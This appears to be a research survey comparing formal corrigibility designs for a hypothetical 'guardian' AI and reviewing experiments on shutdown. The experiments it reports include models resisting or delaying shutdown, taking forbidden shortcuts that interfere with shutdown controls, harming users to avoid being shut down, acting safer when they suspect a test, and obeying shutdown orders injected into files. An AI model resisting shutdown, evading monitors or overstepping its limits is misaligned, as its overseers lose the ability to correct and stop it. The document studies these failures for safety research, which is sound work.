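A further test came closer to the guardian's situation. In 100 scenarios, the model could influence a human overseer, which raised its expected reward overall but lowered its reward for any given length of life. The model trained only for coins did this 91 per cent of the time, and the one trained for neutrality 47 per cent. But an agent that followed Neutrality+ would never have done it, and a model that had merely learned to pick at random would do it about half the time. Cullen and colleagues leave a proper test of Neutrality+ to later work. The coins in the language model's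 main test were worth at most 55, so the experiment can't show whether a trained agent would stay neutral if a longer life offered a million times as much.

### What such an agent gives up

Thorstad compares a useful and neutral agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he would rather have the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent makes the best of its life, however long that turns out to be, but ignores what it could do to live longer.

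In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the delay button, and only the longer run gives it time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a neutral one presses it half the time. Adding more coins to the longer run doesn't change how often the neutral agent presses the button, so its average loss has no upper limit. A neutral guardian might have to choose between a plan that stops one attack and burns out its processors in two days, and a plan that stops ten attacks and keeps them going for a year. Choosing at random, it would stop 5.5 attacks on average instead of ten. If the longer plan stopped 100 attacks, the guardian would stop 50.5 on average.

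Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley replies that Neutrality+ still lets agents be useful, because they pursue their goals like ordinary maximisers that can't affect how long they will run. For a guardian, this is a fair answer as long as its overseers keep it running. If they leave it on for a year, it will do good work throughout.

The reply is weaker when the guardian's survival depends on its own efforts. If an attacker drains its backup batteries, the guardian won't give up even 0.001G to recharge them, because it won't make any sacrifice to keep itself running longer. Its designers would have to assign the maintenance to someone else.

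Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that these agents also treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as guaranteed. After an order to stop, such a guardian might keep preparing its raid in case the switch fails. As Cullen and colleagues describe these agents, the guardian would give that possibility only a small weight, but with 8 billion lives at stake, a one-in-a-million chance still amounts to about 8,000 expected lives.

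### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own method rewrites an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, meaning changes to the goal or a shutdown. The method first gives the agent a working way to refuse updates without penalty, so the agent gains nothing by disabling a switch or deceiving its overseers to avoid them.

The next step removes the agent's reason to refuse updates. For each action, the method estimates how much that action would advance the original goal if the agent refused all updates. The agent receives this amount as soon as it chooses the action, even if it also chooses to accept updates. It receives a small bonus, δ, for accepting. Finally, the agent is made myopic, so it cares only about the reward for its present choice. The long-term effects of a plan still count, because the estimate includes them, but the agent no longer needs to survive to receive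 the reward.

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the overseers will press the switch, their decision carries no information about the attack, and disabling the switch uses up 0.001G:

| Guardian's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Close the laboratories, refuse shutdown | 0.98G | 0.98G |
| Close the laboratories, accept shutdown | 0.49G | 0.98G + δ |
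| Disable the switch first, refuse shutdown | 0.979G | 0.979G |
| Disable the switch first, accept shutdown | 0.979G | 0.979G + δ |

The guardian's best choice is now to close the laboratories with the switch working and to stop if told to. It earns the bonus for being willing to stop, whether or not anyone asks, so it has no reason to provoke anyone into pressing the switch. The bonus doesn't need to grow with the threat because, apart from the bonus, refusing and accepting earn the same amount. A bonus of one unit would in principle be enough even for a threat to 8 billion people, but the 32-bit number format that caused trouble for the compensation term would round it away.

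Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and, until the first request for an update arrives, performs as well as the original. The proof has several conditions:

- The original goal must not place value on the agent's having that goal. An agent that wanted above all to remain a protector of humanity would fail this test.
- For the claim about performance, an action must have the same effects whatever goal lies behind it. This could fail if attackers behaved differently once they knew that people could stop the guardian.
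- The protection covers only requests sent through channels that the designers have designated.
- Disabling those channels must lose the agent something, however little.

The last condition brings back the problem of side benefits, because the transformed goal also rewards taking over the switch's processor to speed up a raid. Since the estimate assumes that the guardian will refuse every update, it also places no value on preparing a handover. Hudson offers an extension meant to ensure that any new agents the guardian builds also accept updates.

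The method also relies heavily on the bonus, δ. If training failed to instil it, the designers would have given the guardian an easy way to refuse and no reason to avoid using it. Hudson reports that the transformation produced the intended behaviour in gridworlds, and that adding it to language models' prompts made them much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could have them shut down.

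### Giving deference the greatest weight

None of these designs makes the guardian ask before it acts. Nayebi does this directly, by rewarding the agent for waiting. His agent adds up five scores, each multiplied by its own weight:

1. Deference, which is +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Keeping the off switch usable.
3. Sending only true messages.
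4. Avoiding large or irreversible effects.
5. Doing its task, with a utility that must lie between −B and B.

With weights α₁ to α₅, an agent that acts instead of waiting loses 2α₁. Nayebi requires this loss to exceed 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅, the most the agent could gain from the scores for truthfulness, caution and the task. With similar conditions on the lower weights, he proves that the best policy in a one-round off-switch game always waits, keeps the switch usable and tells the truth. The result doesn't depend on who holds secret evidence or how often the human makes mistakes.

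The guardian would therefore wait even if p were 0.9999, the overseers decided by tossing a coin, or an attack were minutes away. If the overseers take half a day to decide, a real attack comes after ten days on average, and they wrongly stop 5 per cent of justified closures, nearly 10 per cent of real attacks go ahead. Nayebi separately proves that an agent can be corrigible and still do more harm than good on average. To rule this out, he borrows two conditions from Carey and Everitt: that the overseers are vigilant and that being off does no harm on average.

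The size of the threat affects the calculation through the limit B. Suppose one life counts as one unit, B is 1,000 and the task has a weight of 1. Weights of 4,300 for deference, 2,300 for the switch, 2,200 for truthfulness and 2,100 for caution then satisfy the conditions, as long as an irreversible step always incurs the full penalty for caution. If designers kept these weights but removed the limit, a large enough threat would outweigh them. With L = G and a 5 per cent rate of wrongful stops, acting at once gains about 0.04G. Waiting scores 8,600 more on deference, so if nothing else differed, the guardian would stop waiting once G passed about 218,000.

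Designers therefore have to keep the limit, but it can make the guardian worse at its job. If they cap every utility at 1,000, the guardian treats an attack that would kill 1,000 people as being as serious as one that would kill everyone, and might send its only team of inspectors to the smaller attack. If they instead scale utilities down so that 8 billion lives count as 1,000, then 1,000 lives count as about 0.0001, and a tiny error in the other scores could decide how the guardian responds to an ordinary emergency.

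### Learned scores and small risks

A real guardian would have to learn these scores from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of a failure (not waiting, lying or causing a needless large effect) is then at most Cε, where ε is four times the largest error in the learned total, plus any shortfall in the agent's planning. C gets smaller as the weights rise further above their required minimums.

With the weights above, C is about 0.023. If the learned total is never wrong by more than 1 and the agent plans perfectly, the chance of failure is at most about 9 per cent. But an error of 0.01 in the deference score shifts the total by 43, because the score's weight is 4,300. The bound is then about 4, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Raising the deference weight alone lowers the bound at first, but never below about 2.7, because a heavier weight also magnifies the error.

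The bound also depends on the largest error in any possible situation, including an attack unlike anything in the training data. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of covering enough cases and generalising from them. This problem is hardest for a guardian in the emergency it was built to handle.

There is another gap when the risk is small. Suppose the guardian could do something that made the switch 1 per cent less likely to work. At a weight of 2,300, this would lower its score by only 23 units, so if no other safety score changed, the guardian would do it to save 24 lives. The proof does not cover this case because the one-round game allows only three moves: act, wait or switch off.

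Benavoli and colleagues close this gap by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. They show that if a person's preferences about the task and about shutdown are independent of each other, her utility is a sum of two parts. A valuable enough task can then always outweigh the shutdown instruction. If obeying an order to stop is worth 1,000, the guardian disobeys once G passes about 1,020. Raising the 1,000 only moves the threshold, because ordinary utilities have the Archimedean property, meaning that enough copies of any positive amount exceed any other amount.

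Benavoli and colleagues use non-Archimedean utilities, in which one consideration can be infinitely more important than another. The guardian in effect gives each option two numbers and compares the second only if the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the next. After the person presses the off switch, shutting down scores (1, 0) and closing the laboratories scores (0, 0.98G), so the guardian prefers to shut down however large G is. The person's preferences must also depend on what she has just said, since an order to stay on should count as much as an order to stop. Benavoli and colleagues admit that this is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Learning a single number would not be enough, because a finite number can always be outweighed.

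Giving orders absolute priority makes a guardian's behavior very sensitive to doubt about what it was ordered to do. If only orders to stop have priority, a guardian that sees a one-in-a-billion chance that a burst of static was such an order must shut down, even during a real attack. If orders to stay on have equal priority, it follows whichever order is more likely, whatever the stakes. The priority must also apply before anyone presses the switch, or the guardian could keep the order from reaching it.

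In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) gives an agent two absolute duties: not to interfere with its shutdown button, and to comply if someone presses it. The agent may still prefer that nobody presses it. Barrington argues that such prohibitions are a useful safeguard because if an AI calculates that it should kill millions of people, it is much more likely to have gone wrong than to be right.

To deal with small risks, Barrington proposes rounding. The agent estimates how serious a breach of duty to expect from each action, rounds the result to the nearest multiple of some number, and breaks ties by the value of the consequences. If the guardian rounds to the nearest 0.01, it will never disable the switch outright, but a 0.4 per cent chance of doing so counts as zero, so it could take such chances repeatedly. Barrington suggests making the rounding finer as the agent uses up its allowance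 of risk, but the designers would still have to choose the allowance and define interference without leaving loopholes.

The table compares these designs when overseers wrongly stop some justified closures:

| Design | Does the guardian's confidence matter? | Does the size of the stakes matter? | What is lost when the threat is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch game | Yes, more confidence means less deference | Yes, if G grows faster than L and the overseers' error rates stay fixed | If it defers, closures wrongly stopped or delayed too long; if it acts at once, nothing |
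| Utility indifference | No, if the compensation is exact | No, if the compensation is exact, but small errors and side benefits grow with G | Closures wrongly stopped, and a safe handover |
| Same-length preferences | No | Not for paying to avoid shutdown, but side benefits grow with G | Closures wrongly stopped, work that needs a longer life, and care if shutdown seems near |
| Corrigibility transformation | No | No, as long as disabling the switch always loses something overall | Closures wrongly stopped, and a safe handover |
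| Weighted priorities (Nayebi) | No, if the learned scores are accurate enough | No, as long as task utility stays within B | Closures wrongly stopped or delayed too long, and the ability to tell very large threats apart if B cuts them off |
| Absolute priorities (Benavoli and colleagues, Barrington) | No, once an order is clear | No | Closures wrongly stopped, and any help that carries too great a risk of breaking a duty |

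## Testing whether a trained system accepts shutdown

All of these designs assume that someone can specify what the guardian values. Developers train today's language models on text and then on examples of good behaviour instead of specifying the models' goals, so they have to run experiments to find out how a model treats its off switch.

### What an informative test would vary

A test of the off-switch game would put a model in charge of a simulated emergency and let it either act at once or wait for its overseers. Suppose the model puts the chance of a real attack at 0.9, G equals L, and the overseers decide instantly. They investigate for themselves, never allow a needless closure and wrongly stop 5 per cent of justified ones. By the deference condition, the model then gains 0.055G by waiting. Any one of these changes is enough to reverse that:

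| What the testers change | From | To | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in the threat | 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.04G |
| Rate of wrongful stops | 5% | 20% | −0.08G |
| Ratio of G to L | 1 | 10 | −0.035G |
| Chance that the attack begins during the wait | 0 | 10% | −0.03G |
| Who holds the evidence | Overseers can investigate | Only the model, so they always press | −0.8G |

Other changes should make no difference. An agent that followed the condition would still wait if the testers multiplied both G and L by 1,000, or if the overseers allowed half of all needless closures. A model that resisted more in these versions would be reacting to something outside the theory, such as alarming language.

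The testers could also send a shutdown order and see whether the model obeys. The risk of delay then no longer matters, but the other four predictions stay the same. In the starting case, the order should lower the model's confidence from 0.9 to about 0.31, and the model should comply.

The test only works if the model itself is confident, and writing "there is a 99 per cent chance of an attack" in a prompt doesn't make a model believe it. Testers would do better to give the model evidence of known strength, ask it to estimate the chance of an attack, and check that its other choices fit that estimate.

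### What a result would show about the theory

A language model might accept or resist shutdown without weighing expected utilities. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models did well on psychological tests of decision-making, including two gambling tasks. So models can handle risk when a task requires it, but they may not treat an order to stop as a gamble.

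*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) includes a more direct test. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, but picking 3 also brings a shutdown whose length the testers grade from 0 to 10. A model that consistently dislikes shutdown might pick 3 when the shutdown is short, but would stop doing so past a certain length. If a model's choices jumped back and forth as the length increased, no single utility function would describe them.

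Training can also change how a model responds to shutdown while the payoffs stay the same. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk*, trained models on written sets of principles. Models trained to be subordinate to humans showed the fewest attitudes and behaviours that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI, such as wanting freedom from monitoring, but they were also the easiest to misuse. Models trained to resemble Aristotle's virtuous person showed more of these attitudes and behaviours with more training. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained to argue for their own continued operation, for instance by saying that a shutdown would lose unfinished work. Auditors tested them in 36 scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats.

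If a model changed from waiting to acting in all five rows of the table, and kept waiting in the control cases, it would at least behave like the agent in the off-switch game. If it accepted shutdown in every row, it might be indifferent, give orders absolute priority, or have a habit of following instructions. Offering a small side benefit for disabling the switch would help distinguish these explanations, because an indifferent agent would disable the switch to get it, while an agent with an absolute duty to leave the switch alone would not.

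### Arithmetic interrupted by a shutdown notice

No published experiment covered here varies all five factors. In the best-known experiment, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, they showed the model a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

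An instruction to comply with shutdown requests lowered the rate of shutdown resistance to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When told to comply even if shutdown interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when it was told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated the cause in 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure:

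| What the model was told | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| To comply if a shutdown notice appears | 84% |
| That shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to carry it out | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

The two clearest versions also removed resistance in o3 and o4-mini, with 500 runs each. All three models always complied when the notice came after they had finished the problems. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models were unsure which instruction took priority, and that the experiment offers little evidence of a drive to survive. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere. The clarified prompts from the original experimenters worked less well, even in their own version of the test.

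A commenter objected that a model can infer that staying on would help it finish a task and still give more weight to an explicit instruction. If so, clearer wording would override that reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrow motive: the model resists shutdown only because it would stop the assigned task. That motive is enough to cause trouble with a guardian, as it is with the coffee robot.

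The off-switch game can't explain the full compliance. The shutdown notice arrives at a fixed point regardless of the quality of the model's answers, so it carries no information about them. A robot whose only goal is to get the mathematics right therefore has no reason to defer to it. The models behaved more as if the instruction had put shutdown above the task, but complying meant giving up only a few correct answers.

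Thorstad gives four reasons for not drawing conclusions about catastrophes from the experiment by Schlatter and colleagues:

- None of the models would have caused an existential catastrophe, or any significant harm, by carrying on.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The problem lay largely with Grok 4, and most results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
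- Rajamanoharan and Nanda removed the resistance with clearer instructions.

The first reason is the strongest, but it also limits how much reassurance we can take about a guardian AI, because nobody would have been harmed if the models had stopped. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test Grok 4, the model whose resistance was hardest to remove.

### Shutdown requests in the middle of ordinary work

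A newer method deals with the second reason by using many tasks. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) takes a record of an AI agent at work, cuts it off at some point, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone, refuse or ask to have the request's digital signature checked, which confirms whether the request came from the authorised operator. Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorem, is a co-author.

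The experiment used 50 records from each of three collections: software bugs to fix (SWE-bench Verified), tasks on a computer's command line (Terminal-Bench 2) and real developers' conversations with an AI assistant (SWE-chat). Testing seven models with six wordings of the request at ten positions in each record gave 63,000 tests. The table gives the percentage of responses that did not comply. The last column comes from a smaller set of runs in which the model could not check the signature.

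| Model | Software bugs | Command line | Developer conversations | Command line, no signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 |

Much of the resistance therefore seems to come from doubt about who sent the request. On the command-line tasks, 39 per cent of the non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. But in the developer conversations, 61 per cent of non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine, and the most common stated reason was that the task took priority. The reasons the models gave may not be the real causes.

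A request saying that the task had been cancelled and the work would not be used produced the lowest non-compliance in all three collections. An expected utility maximiser would behave this way, because it would gain nothing by finishing. However, a plain order from a human overseer, which left the value of the task unchanged, did almost as well in the developer conversations and best of all when there was no signature check.

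Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, Grok 4.6 for 15, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. The models had no way to check the source of a request, and those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were often the easiest to stop with a false one. An attacker could stop a guardian the same way.

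The method is a limited test of the off-switch game. It measures only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives, so a model that had talked its operator out of sending one would count as fully compliant. The tasks also involve only software, with no disaster to prevent.

Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The average scores were 0.95 for the software bugs, 0.98 for the command-line tasks and 0.79 for the developer conversations. Transcripts from real deployment scored 0.81, so the developer conversations looked no more like tests than real work did.

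A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters more when the stakes in the test are imaginary. Suppose a model values obeying an order as much as saving 10 lives, and disobeying would save 100. It would disobey in a real emergency. But if it thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that the emergency is real, disobeying would save 5 lives on average, so it obeys and appears safer than it is.

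### Raising the stakes

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to varying G. The researchers gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an approved method and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In some tasks, the shortcut meant interfering with shutdown controls. Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

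Describing success as critical did not change the rate (0.0 percentage points), and adding an existential framing lowered it by 0.5 points. Blocking the approved method raised it by 15.7 points, from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models used it 7.6 points less often if it didn't help with the task.

The theory predicts almost the same pattern even if the size of the stakes does affect models. Models completed about 99 per cent of the tasks when the approved method was available, so a shortcut could add very little, however important success was. Higher stakes should matter most when the approved method is blocked, but none of the eight versions combined high stakes with a blocked method. A guardian that thinks its overseers are about to let an attack happen faces both a blocked method and the highest possible stakes.

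### When people would die

A limited search found no experiment in which switching off the AI system itself would kill people or let a disaster happen. A guardian would believe that accepting shutdown kills people, but some experiments test the reverse case, in which accepting it would protect someone. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations from 2025 in which models harmed a user to avoid being shut down, and Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, reports that some models let a person die.

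The closest test from 2026 examined whether models would switch off life support, not whether they would accept being switched off themselves. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put models in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat and instructed them to keep four crew members alive. An attacker then sent messages to persuade the model that this was not its job. Life support was shut down in 90 of the 720 episodes that passed technical checks, and in 35 of those 90 the whole crew died while the model kept it off.

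In a control version, similar messages asked the model only to skip a harmless check. An agent that gave great weight to human life should refuse the lethal request more often, but no model showed a statistically significant difference in that direction. GPT-5.6 refused the lethal request less often than the harmless one when its instructions presented the messages as coming from a trusted source. It had life support off at the end of at least one shift in 13 of 17 episodes, and skipped the check in 5 of 17. That difference could be due to chance, given how many comparisons Habdank made. Models that refused both requests, such as Claude Sonnet 5, provide no evidence either way.

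The source of the messages mattered a great deal. One model always carried out the lethal request when its instructions presented the messages as its own assignment, and always refused when they came from a peer. This doesn't look like the behaviour of an agent comparing G with L. But some models may not have believed that anyone would die. In 75 per cent of its episodes, Grok 4.7 mentioned a simulation before the attack began.

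The habitat scenario could be adapted to test a guardian. The crew would depend on the AI system staying on, and mission control would order it to shut down, believing it was faulty. Testers would vary how often mission control had been wrong before. They could then compare the model's choices with the deference condition, but only if the model believed the danger was real.
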